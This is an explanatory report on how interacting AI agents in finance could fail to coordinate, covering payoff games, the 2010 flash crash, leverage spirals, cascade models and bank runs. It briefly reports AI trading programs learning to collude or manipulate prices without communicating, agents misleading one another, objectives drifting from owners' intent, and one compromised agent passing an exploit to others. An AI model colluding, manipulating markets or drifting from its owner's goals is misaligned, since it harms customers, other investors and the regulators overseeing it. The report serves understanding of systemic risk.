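# Coordination failures among interacting AI systems in financial infrastructure

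## What does it mean for AI systems in finance to fail to coordinate?

A coordination failure occurs when parties reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached, because each acts on what it expects the others to do. The best-known example is a run on a sound bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to, even though they would all do better to leave it in. Economists worked out this logic for people, but banks, funds and payment firms are now starting to hand some of the same decisions to AI agents. These are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as placing an order or making a payment, rather than only giving advice.

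AI systems in finance can fail to coordinate even when none of them malfunctions. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which is responsible for the stability of the UK financial system, examined this problem in November 2026. According to the summary in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent works as its owner intended.

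### The shared systems, and where AI sits in them

Financial infrastructure consists of the shared systems through which money and securities move: payment systems, exchanges, clearing houses, securities depositories (which record who owns which share or bond) and the large banks that connect to them. Some of these are key institutions, meaning that their failure would interrupt services that many others need.

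When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the paying bank sends an instruction to a payment system, which moves the amount from the first bank's account to the second's. For large sums, these accounts are usually at the central bank. Once the transfer reaches settlement finality, nobody can legally undo it, and a mistaken payment comes back only if somebody sends a new one. The stakes are therefore higher when software pays without asking than when it only suggests a payment. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from June, Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants have mainly used agents for recommendations while humans execute the transaction, but that technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate the last step. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) mentions several pilots of payments by agents among the applications to a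 testing programme at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms.

An exchange matches buyers with sellers by keeping a list of standing offers and pairing each incoming order with the best price on the list. A market's liquidity is the amount that can be traded without moving the price much. When the list is thin, one big order uses up the offers at several prices and the price jumps. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a research article by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues for the European Central Bank, puts algorithmic trading based on machine learning at 60–70% of equity volume in the United States and other major markets. This is compatible with Breeden's remark that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, because a program that has learned to split a large order into small ones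 counts as a trading algorithm even though it doesn't decide what the fund should own.

A clearing house, or central counterparty, stands between buyer and seller and guarantees both sides of a trade, so the seller still gets the money if the buyer goes bust before paying. To back this guarantee, it collects margin, a deposit of cash or safe securities, from its members. It recalculates the margin as prices move and can demand more at short notice, and a member that cannot pay is in default. Public evidence on AI inside clearing houses is thin. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms, grouped market infrastructure companies with payment firms, exchanges, e-money issuers and credit reference agencies, so it gives no separate figure for clearing houses. The clearer way for AI to affect a clearing house is through its members. If their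 trading programs all sell at once, prices fall, margin calls go up, and the members need cash at the same time as everyone else.

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at once, and lend the money out for years. A bank's liquidity is the cash it can pay out now, and a bank can run short of it even if all its loans are good. Banks also connect their customers to the other three kinds of system. AI in this part of finance does mostly office work. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 79% of the fintechs and traditional institutions that responded were at least piloting AI for process automation, 74% for customer support, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. The agents that worry supervisors may instead belong to the bank's customers. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*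 reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that a bank may be unable to confirm whether a customer really authorised the agent trying to use the account.

### Two funds, hold or sell

A small game shows how sensible decisions can lead to a bad result. Two funds own the same bond, and each must hold or sell before seeing what the other does. The first number in each cell is Fund A's payoff.

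| | Fund B holds | Fund B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund A holds** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Fund A sells** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

If both funds hold, the bond pays out in full and each gets 10. If only one sells, it finds buyers at a tolerable price and gets 6. The fund that holds gets 0, because the other's sale marks down its bond, which alarms its investors, and it ends up in a fire sale, a forced and hurried sale at a price below what the asset would fetch with time. If both sell, they push the price down and each gets 4.

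Suppose Fund A thinks Fund B will hold with probability *p*. Holding then earns A an average of 10*p*. Selling earns 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which is 4 + 2*p*. Holding is the better choice only if

10*p* > 4 + 2*p*, that is, *p* > 1/2.

So a fund that puts the chance at 60% should hold, and a fund that puts it at 40% should sell. The same calculation applies to Fund B. If both funds are confident, they both hold and end up with 10 each. If both are nervous, they both sell and end up with 4 each. In either case, neither fund regrets its choice given what the other did. The bond is the same in both cases, and only the funds' expectations differ. What A expects of B depends on what A thinks B expects of A, and so on. A rumour that everyone knows to be false can therefore still set off sales if each fund thinks the other might act on it.

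The threshold of one half depends on these payoffs and rises with the reward for selling first. If the lone seller gets 8 instead of 6 because it has a faster way out, holding makes sense only above a probability of two thirds. Coordination is also harder with more funds. If there are ten, holding might pay 10 if all nine others hold and 0 otherwise, while selling pays 6 if the nine hold and 4 otherwise. Each fund then needs a better than even chance that *all nine* others will hold. If the others decide independently, each of them has to hold with a probability of about 93%.

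The assumption that AI systems act independently is questionable. Ten funds that run copies of one model on the same data will tend to hold together or sell together. This is called herding: many participants take the same action at the same time, because they copy one another or read the same signal in the same way. The 93% no longer applies, since one fund's decision largely determines the others'. Herding produces the good outcome if all ten funds hold. But if the shared model's output leads them to sell, none of them is left to buy.

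A joint loss is a coordination failure only if the funds could have done better by acting together. Suppose the bond has gone bad, so that holding together pays only 3 each. Then selling is better at every value of *p*, both funds sell, and the 4 they get is the best they could jointly have done. An outside observer would see two funds selling into a falling price whether or not it was a coordination failure. Calling a crash a coordination failure therefore requires a claim about what the asset was worth to a patient owner, which is usually disputed.

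### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of AI agents can also fail in other ways. The most widely cited classification of multi-agent failures comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts failures by how far the agents' goals overlap and whether we want the agents to cooperate.

Hammond and colleagues use *miscoordination* for cases where agents have the same goal and still fail to reach it. The goals must be strictly identical, as they are for teammates who win or lose together but not for rivals who want the same prize. Identical goals are rare among humans but easy to give to software, and they think the most likely setting is a single owner who deploys several agents on one job. A bank could already do this by having one agent send out the day's payments and another lend spare cash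 overnight, with both told to serve the bank's interest. If both agents count the same £50 million as available, the bank could be short of cash by late afternoon even though each followed its instructions.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a driving simulation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for an ambulance (pull to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull to the left), then put both on the same road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The exact rate deserves little weight because the researchers trained the conflict into the models and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. But the experiment shows that models can fail to coordinate when each follows a sound rule, if the rules are incompatible. Payment agents could easily fail in the same way if one resends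 an instruction when no confirmation arrives within a minute and the other treats every instruction as a new payment.

The hold-or-sell game fails the strict test because the funds do not rank all the outcomes alike. If A alone sells, A gets 6 and B gets 0. Hammond and colleagues also allow the term when agents share a substantial interest without having identical goals. The game meets this looser test because both funds most prefer the outcome in which they both hold.

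Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* for any outcome among agents with partly opposed goals that could have been better for some without being worse for others. Read literally, that includes the double sale, so the line between conflict and the wider sense of miscoordination is blurry. The difference is clearer if we change one number. Suppose the lone seller gets 12. Selling now earns 4 + 8*p* on average, which is more than the 10*p* from holding at every probability from zero to one. Both funds sell and both get 4, as before, but now even a fund that was certain the other would hold would sell, because 12 is more than 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Hammond and colleagues' examples of conflict include a study in which AI agents learn to manipulate a financial market, each profiting by misleading the rest.

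In *collusion*, agents cooperate where the public wants them to compete. Market makers, for example, are firms that post prices at which they will buy and sell, and they profit from the gap between the two. Two market makers' programs may each learn that a wide gap is profitable as long as the other's stays wide. Customers then pay more on every trade, even if the programs never communicate. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on *Financial Times* reporting, describes Wharton School simulations in which trading programs came to manipulate prices without communicating. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the FPC, listed collusion among his worries about trading agents, alongside volatility and the loss of liquidity. Collusion is not a coordination failure by the definition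 above, because the colluding firms succeed and their customers bear the loss, though much the same abilities in the agents produce it.

Sorting the cases matters because they call for different remedies. Agents with identical goals can solve most of their problems by talking, because one can announce what it will do, the rest can follow, and none has a reason to lie. Talking helps much less in the hold-or-sell game. A fund that has decided to sell gets 6 if the other holds and 4 if the other sells, so it will promise to hold whatever it plans to do, and the other fund learns nothing from the promise. A commitment mechanism, which lets a party bind its future actions so that others can rely on them, would help. But a mechanism that lets two funds commit to holding could also let two market makers commit to a wide gap. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get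 better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they warn that more capable agents may produce worse outcomes in cases of conflict and collusion.

### Four ways one system reaches another

The two funds in the game never communicated with each other, and most automated systems in finance don't either. These systems affect one another through prices, balance sheets, direct messages and contracts, and shared suppliers.

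Prices are the fastest and most anonymous channel. When one program sells, the price falls, and many other programs use the lower price to decide what to do next. The standard example is the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. It involved trading programs much simpler than today's agents. Breeden is concerned that if agents respond alike to the same trigger, they could amplify volatility through this same channel in a market already under stress.

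Balance sheets connect firms more slowly but more tightly, because one firm's asset is another firm's debt. When a fund sells, its clearing house may call margin from another member, which then withdraws cash from its bank, and the bank calls in loans. Deposits are also a balance-sheet link. Barr fears that legitimate agents, acting for ordinary customers at machine speed, could accelerate a bank run beyond what the usual safeguards can handle. This could happen without collusion or faulty software, because each agent responsible for keeping its owner's savings safe would have a reason to move them.

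Direct messages and contracts between agents are the newest channel and still mostly a prospect. Breeden describes AI firms and payment systems each developing their own protocols for agents to deal with one another and with merchants, and worries that these will become walled gardens. Business Quarter reports that some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, and the FPC regards the questions of liability and compensation as unresolved. Settling a dispute between two agents requires establishing which system started the transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

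Firms' AI systems can also fail together because they share suppliers. Two banks that never trade with each other may rent computing from the same company and use the same model. In the Bank and FCA's survey of October 2026, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported provider relationships and the three largest sellers of access to AI models for 54%, according to a digest by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance counted firms instead of relationships and found similar concentration, with 76% of its industry respondents using models from OpenAI. An outage at a shared supplier can disrupt many firms at once. The Financial Policy Committee's *Financial Stability in Focus* noted in April 2025 that even when models are running normally, a common weakness in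 widely used ones could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and so misprice the same loans.

Testing a program alone, the usual way to check software, does not catch failures through any of the four channels. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that one cannot deduce from its individual components, because it arises through their interaction. Fund A's program in the game would pass any test its owner set for it, because it correctly sells when it predicts that the other fund will sell. The FCA's *The Mills Review* (July 2026) concludes that supervisors face a shift in risk from harm inside one firm towards harm across the system as AI moves from recommending to acting.

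### How far firms have gone

Less of this describes finance today than the headline figures suggest. The best source for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, its fourth such survey with the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. Legal 500 explains that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, but that the detailed findings draw on the 105 that completed the full questionnaire and describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector.

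Of those 105 firms, 80% used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% (two firms) used agents with broad autonomy. The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds. Business Quarter describes the 80% this way, while Legal 500 and Lewis Silkin give it as the share of firms with any agents at all. Both can be right if nearly every firm with agents has some that only advise.

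What firms let AI agents do is more informative than how many firms have them. Firms were willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding help and messages to customers, but fewer than 10% used or planned to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, Lewis Silkin reports. Large firms are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网. However, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of all the systems that firms rated as highly important, so if a few institutions changed their minds, the use of AI across the sector would change faster than the percentage of firms could show.

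The worldwide figure looks higher. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintechs, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Among the fintechs and traditional institutions, which it groups as "industry", 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI. Reuters (2026) repeated the number when it covered the June proposals of the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators of the G20 countries. But the 52% includes 29% that were only running pilots, and just 23% had gone further. Fintechs also raise the average, because they outnumber traditional institutions in the sample and report more adoption (57% against 45%). The figure gives a payments start-up testing an agent in customer support the same weight as a global bank.

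Other counts are higher still. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That means about 58% of firms have autonomous agents, compared with the 2% with broad autonomy in Britain. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but different meanings of "autonomy" probably explain more. An agent that can close a support ticket unaided has some autonomy, even if it cannot sell a bond.

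The official judgement is closer to the low figures. According to Business Quarter's account of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), dated 26 November, the FPC judges that the use of agents in systemically important functions remains limited, and asks for safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give these systems.

Because so few agents have such authority, nobody has yet observed many of them in a real market under stress. The available evidence is of three kinds, which are easy to confuse. The first is real crashes, such as that of 2010, which involved older trading programs. The second is simulations, which researchers have so far had to rely on to study how AI agents behave in a falling market. In Project Logos, for instance, the Bank of England works with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to run language-model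 agents as portfolio managers in an artificial market and see which design features lead to herding. The third is forecasts, including what Hall and Barr say about agents colluding or speeding up bank runs.

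## How can trading programs turn a small price fall into a crash?

Trading programs can turn a small price fall into a crash when the fall makes them sell. Each sale lowers the price a little more, which triggers further sales. How far the price drops depends largely on how many buyers remain. The best-documented case is still the flash crash of 6 May 2010, in which the most important program followed a simple rule. Investigators later reconstructed the afternoon almost second by second.

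### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Most accounts of the 2010 flash crash rest on *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, published that September by staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds an analysis of the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the crash, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A fund worried that its shares will fall can keep them and sell E-minis, so that gains on the contracts offset losses on the shares.

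US shares had been falling for most of the day, partly because of the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:40 p.m. in New York, the S&P 500 was 4.35% below its previous close, according to slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, had started to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

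Such a rule is meant to keep the program's sales small relative to the market. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells about 9,000 in the next. If volume doubles, it sells 18,000. This makes sense when volume is high because many people want to buy, but it works badly when traders are reselling the same contracts to each other.

On 6 May, the early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon tried to sell what they had bought, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press article that quotes the staff report, gives these figures. The sell program's rule tied its sales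 to trading volume, so all this trading allowed it to sell more.

Meanwhile, standing orders to buy fell to fewer than 1,050 contracts by 2:45:28, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. FOW reports that their value dropped from $6 billion to $58 million. The index future lost 1.7% in about 15 seconds. The regulators' staff suggested that prices were moving so fast that long-term investors and arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough.

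At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the plunge.

Individual shares took longer to recover than the futures. Arbitrageurs had spread the selling from Chicago to New York by buying E-minis while selling shares, or funds that track the same index. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, says Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The company had an interest in drawing attention to the stock exchanges, but the regulators' staff describe the same delay. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading shares when prices moved too far, and the firms then scaled back or left the market. Some of the remaining orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder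 prices that market makers post far from the market price because they must always quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled many of them.

At its worst, between 2:45 and 2:47, the S&P 500 was 8.58% below the previous close. It was down 4.90% at 3:00 and 3.30% at the end of the day. The speed of the recovery is the best reason to call the episode a coordination failure, because it suggests that the shares were worth much more to a patient owner than their lowest prices. The episode does not meet the strict definition, since those who bought at the bottom profited. But the sellers and the firms that withdrew could have done better if enough of them had stayed and bought.

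### What caused it

The regulators' staff identified the $4.1 billion sale as the start of the chain of events. It produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. It is less clear how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never sold to existing bids and only posted offers for buyers to accept. Menkveld and Yueshen, economists who studied the program's trades, found that half its sell orders were market orders, which take the best bid available. Kirilenko and colleagues describe this disagreement without taking a side.

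The timing of the sale is evidence against blaming the program alone. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, when the market was near its low. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it finished within 20 minutes of starting, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so in the few minutes after the low, while the price was recovering. The program sold more contracts during the rebound than during the crash under the same rule, and the price moved differently because of who was willing to buy.

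High-frequency traders are the other main suspected cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether these firms behaved differently once prices collapsed. They used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts. They identified the accounts that traded heavily but held only small positions, and labelled the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They based these labels on trading in the three days before the crash, so a firm's behaviour on 6 May could not affect its label. They then measured how each group's holdings changed with the price, second by second.

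On ordinary days the 16 high-frequency trading accounts tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, within the same second. Slower market makers did the reverse, as one would expect of firms that make money by buying from people in a hurry to sell. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not. The high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, as the price dropped further. A firm that had tested its program from Monday to Wednesday would already have seen the trading pattern it followed during Thursday's crash.

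These firms also had little room to absorb the sale. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the high-frequency traders and market makers combined never held more than 6,000, less than a twelfth of the sell order. The gap between long-term selling and long-term buying reached about 30,000 contracts in the minutes before the low, and arbitrageurs and similar traders absorbed most of it.

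In a May 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. In the journal version, they describe how holdings and prices moved together but draw no conclusion about cause, because each affects the other.

In April 2015, five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Just before the crash, he had placed E-mini sell orders worth about $200 million and changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC concluded that he was "at least significantly responsible" for the order imbalance in the market. He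 pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

Sarao's guilty plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not how much his orders contributed to the crash. They were about a twentieth of the size of the mutual fund's sale, and he had been doing much the same since 2009 without a comparable collapse. His orders could still have had an outsized effect, because many programs react to the balance between offers and bids. False offers make those programs predict a fall and hold back from buying. On this account, Sarao's orders reduced the number of buyers, the mutual fund's program exhausted the remaining demand, and high-frequency traders sped up the last part of the drop. Nobody has established how much each contributed.

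Some episodes have no obvious cause. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond fell by 16 basis points (0.16 percentage points) and rebounded, all within about 12 minutes. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so this was a flash *rally*. US authorities investigated jointly and reported in 2015 that they had found no single trigger. This is arguably more worrying than the crash of 2010, because the market for US government debt is so large and regulators cannot watch for a trigger they have not identified.

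### A loop with numbers

A price fall can cause further falls simply because investors have borrowed and must keep their debts in proportion to their assets, even if nobody spoofs and no program has a badly chosen rule. The following first-order illustration keeps the main effect and ignores smaller corrections.

Suppose a group of funds owns assets worth 100 billion, financed with 20 billion of their own money (equity) and 80 billion of borrowed money. Their leverage, assets divided by equity, is five. That is the most their lenders will accept, and the funds want to stay at that limit.

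Now the price falls by 2%. The assets are worth 98 billion, but the debt is still 80 billion, so equity falls to 18 billion and leverage rises to about 5.4. At that level of equity, the funds may hold only 5 × 18 = 90 billion of assets, so they must sell about 8 billion and use the cash to repay debt.

If each 1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.1%, these sales cause a second fall, of 0.8%. As each 1% fall makes the funds sell about 4 billion, the second fall leads to sales of 3.2 billion and a third fall of 0.32%. Each fall is 0.4 times the one before, and the total is

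2% + 0.8% + 0.32% + … = 2% ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 3.3%.

The multiplier is 0.4 because each 1% fall triggers 4 billion of sales, and each billion lowers the price by 0.1%. If the market is thinner and each billion lowers the price by 0.2%, the multiplier is 0.8, and an initial 2% fall grows to 2% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10%. At 0.25% per billion, the multiplier is 1, so each fall is as large as the last and the total grows without limit.

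| Price impact of 1 billion sold | Second fall | Third fall | Total, first-order | Total if holdings shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.32% | 3.3% | about 3.2% |
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.28% | 10% | about 6.5% |
| 0.25% | 2% | 2% | no limit | about 10% |

The last column corrects the largest simplification, which is that the funds' holdings stay at 100 billion. After the first round they own 90 billion, so the next 1% fall forces them to sell 3.6 billion instead of 4 billion. The correction barely matters in the mild case, but it limits the otherwise unlimited fall to about 10%, because real funds eventually run out of assets to sell.

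The example also keeps the price impact fixed while the price falls, which makes it too optimistic. On 6 May 2010 buy orders shrank by 99%, so by 2:45 p.m. a sale that the market could have absorbed in the morning moved the price much further. As buyers leave, a market can move from the first row of the table to the third.

No fund in the example has made a mistake. If all of them waited, the price would stay 2% lower and leverage would stay at 5.4, which might be tolerable for an afternoon. But a fund that waits alone breaches its limit and still loses money when the others' sales push the price down. The loop also works upwards. When prices rise, equity grows, the funds can borrow more, and their purchases push the price up again.

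### Cascades as chains of events

The same arithmetic appears in a model of AI agents from two economists in the Federal Reserve System. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a Hawkes process, a random sequence of events in which each event raises the chance of others for a while. Earthquakes and their aftershocks are the usual comparison. In its simplest form, the rate at which events occur at time *t* is

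λ(*t*) = μ + *n* × Σ *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ).

Here μ is the background rate, the rate at which events occur for outside reasons. The sum runs over all past events, which happened at times *t*ᵢ. The function *g* describes how the influence of each event fades over time, and it integrates to one. The *branching ratio*, *n*, is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly.

Suppose *n* is 0.5. One event triggers half an event on average, which triggers a quarter, and so on. Counting the first event, the expected size of the whole cascade is

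1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*),

provided that *n* is below one. To see why, call the expected size *S*. A cascade consists of its first event plus *n* smaller cascades of the same expected size, so *S* = 1 + *nS*, and therefore *S* = 1/(1 − *n*). A ratio of 0.5 gives two events per cascade, 0.8 gives five and 0.95 gives twenty. The long-run average rate of events is μ/(1 − *n*). When *n* reaches one there is no stable average, and above one the number of events can explode.

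In Nagaraj and Lee's full version, each agent has its own rate, and a table records how many further events one agent's event will trigger at each of the others. The table's largest eigenvalue takes the place of *n*. They also calculate that dividing a fleet of identical agents into *m* groups that cannot affect one another lowers the branching ratio from *n* to *n*/*m*. A fleet at 1.5, which would explode, drops to 0.75 when split in two. Such a split may be practical for agents that share a tool or exchange messages, but it is much harder for agents that trade in one market, because they all see the same price.

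Nagaraj and Lee use a Hawkes process to model harmful actions by agents, such as one compromised agent passing an exploit to the next. They do not model price falls or a market in which agents sell to each other. Their process and the leverage example both sum a geometric series, so in each a multiplier of 0.8 makes the total five times the initial amount.

The result also depends on Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions. In their model, one event can only make others more likely, so no agent ever has a calming effect, and the branching ratio stays constant. The simple formula also treats all agents as identical. The parameter values are illustrative, not based on data from real deployments, and Nagaraj and Lee call calibration "the central open problem". Their simulations match the formula to within about 1%, which confirms the algebra but doesn't show how banks' agents behave.

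The formula would be hard to calibrate when the branching ratio, *n*, is close to one, where accuracy matters most, because small errors in measuring *n* become large errors in the forecast. A ratio of 0.90 means cascades of ten events on average, and 0.98 means fifty. At 0.95, Nagaraj and Lee's simulated rates varied so much that they left that case out of their accuracy figure. Calibration would be even harder for a supervisor with a few months of messy data from a real market.

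### What AI agents change

The most obvious difference is speed. Agents could speed up decisions that people used to make over hours or days, such as whether to cut a position, call in a loan or leave a market. Speed matters less for placing orders, because high-frequency traders were already sending messages within milliseconds in 2010. A large language model (LLM) is slower than that, since it has to work through a written description of its situation before it acts. In the leverage example, the funds might have taken a week to sell their 8 billion. If agents do it in a minute, the total is the same as long as each billion moves the price by the same amount. But each billion will probably move the price more, because pension funds and other slow buyers need time to notice that something is cheap. That larger price impact raises the multiplier.

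The funds in the example all sold at once because they had the same leverage limit, so the loop can occur even when trading programs are trained differently. Similar training is a separate problem, because agents built on the same model could herd even without such a limit. Using different models would help, but a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee gives a reason to doubt that it is enough. The simulated agents share no model and face no common shock, but each adjusts its behaviour to the average behaviour of the others, with a weight of 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress. This multiplies the effect of any disturbance by 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.1, in calm conditions and by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, under stress. Average harm in the worst 5% of cases was about 70% higher than average harm overall, and adding more agents did not reduce it.

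Nagaraj and Lee emphasize that the jump from 0.1 to 0.6 is an assumption. If agents attend to each other no more closely under stress than on a quiet day, this extra risk disappears. The researchers suggest that experiments on herding could measure the difference. The assumption is plausible, because an agent's own information is usually good enough to act on when markets are quiet, but in a crash the other agents' actions may be the most important information it has.

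Agents also learn much of their behaviour in training, whereas programmers wrote the rules of the 2010 sell program. Anyone at the mutual fund could have read "9% of the last minute's volume" and asked what would happen if volume rose for a bad reason. Apparently nobody did, so a readable rule doesn't guarantee that someone will notice the problem. But after the crash, investigators could point to the rule and explain what it had done. An agent that has learned when to sell has no such written rule, and its owner may know how it behaves only in the conditions the tests covered, which may not include a crash because crashes are rare.

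The 2010 program took no account of price, whereas a human trader would have stopped to ask why the market had just lost 5%. An LLM agent instructed to sell carefully might well stop too, which would help the market. But many buyers also stopped to think that afternoon, and their absence made the fall worse, so the same caution can hurt the market when the agent is a buyer.

### Do agents buy or sell when prices fall?

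Breeden warns that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same trigger. She adds that this is especially likely if their objectives drift from what their owners or public policy intended, a form of the misalignment that researchers have seen in some AI models. She concludes that the authorities can no longer only check whether each firm uses its models well, and must also be able to observe and contain what the models do together. She gives no example of AI agents amplifying a real price fall.

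AI agents could also make markets calmer. If they differ in their data, goals and time horizons, some will want to buy what others are selling. If they are better informed than the programs of 2010, they may recognise that a price is falling because of one badly executed order rather than bad news, and buy for profit. In the 2010 crash, anyone who bought E-minis at 2:45:28 and held them for 20 minutes made a good return.

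In the leverage example, the size of the crash depends heavily on whether other agents buy or sell as prices fall. The indebted funds sell 4 billion for every 1% fall. If each billion sold moves the price by 0.2%, an initial 2% fall becomes 10%. Adding agents that buy 2 billion for every 1% fall cuts net sales to 2 billion and the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.4, so the total fall is only 3.3%. If those agents instead sell 1 billion for every 1% fall, the multiplier rises to 1 and the total fall has no limit in this first-order calculation. Breeden and the optimists disagree about whether such agents would buy or sell in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee's cascade model cannot settle the disagreement because it assumes that one agent's action never lowers the risk at another.

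The events of 2010 partly support both sides. Arbitrageurs and similar traders absorbed most of the imbalance in E-minis, which supports the optimists. But many were probably selling shares at the same time, so they moved the pressure to another market as much as they relieved it. An agent that steadies one market by selling in another would look much more helpful to the first market's exchange than to a regulator that watches both.

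Some firms stayed out of the market until they had checked their data and systems, because the prices on their screens looked like errors. An agent that could make these checks in a second might have returned sooner. But Sarao's fake orders show that someone can plant misleading information, and agents that read the order book in similar ways could all be misled at once.

However, more information would not give anyone more capital. The firms that stood between buyers and sellers in 2010 held at most 6,000 contracts, partly because it is expensive to keep money ready for a crash that may not come for years. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by the economists Huang and Wang in which this expense leads market makers to hold too little capacity to absorb a large sale. In that model, the next buyer steps in only once the price has fallen far enough to make up for the risk. An AI agent may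 work out faster than a person that an asset is cheap, but it can buy only as much as its owner's capital and risk limits allow.

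## How can AI agents drain a sound bank or stall a payment system?

AI agents can drain a sound bank if enough of them move their owners' deposits out before the bank can turn its loans into cash. They can stall a payment system if each one holds back its own payments until the others have paid. Either can happen without a market crash first. Both problems are much older than AI, and economists' models of them help separate what agents would change from what was already fragile.

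### How a run breaks a sound bank

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, gives the standard account of how a run can drain a sound bank. The bank in their model takes deposits from people who don't know when they will need the money, and puts most of it into investments that pay well only if held long enough. Normally few people need cash early, so the bank can promise everyone instant access. But it pays depositors in order of arrival until the money runs out, so those who expect a rush do best to join it, even if they don't need the cash.

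A hypothetical bank has 100 in deposits, and holds 20 in cash and 90 in loans. Borrowers will repay the loans in full over several years, but the bank would get only half their value if it sold them today. The bank is sound because it owns 110 and owes 100.

Suppose depositors withdraw 30. The bank pays the first 20 from cash and sells loans worth 20 to raise the other 10. It now has 70 of loans against 70 of deposits, so its cushion is gone but it can still repay everyone. Any further withdrawal makes it insolvent, because it must sell loans worth 2 for every 1 it pays out.

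| Withdrawn today | Loans sold, at full value | Loans left | Deposits left | Backing for each 1 still deposited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 90 | 80 | more than 1 |
| 30 | 20 | 70 | 70 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 65 | 90 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

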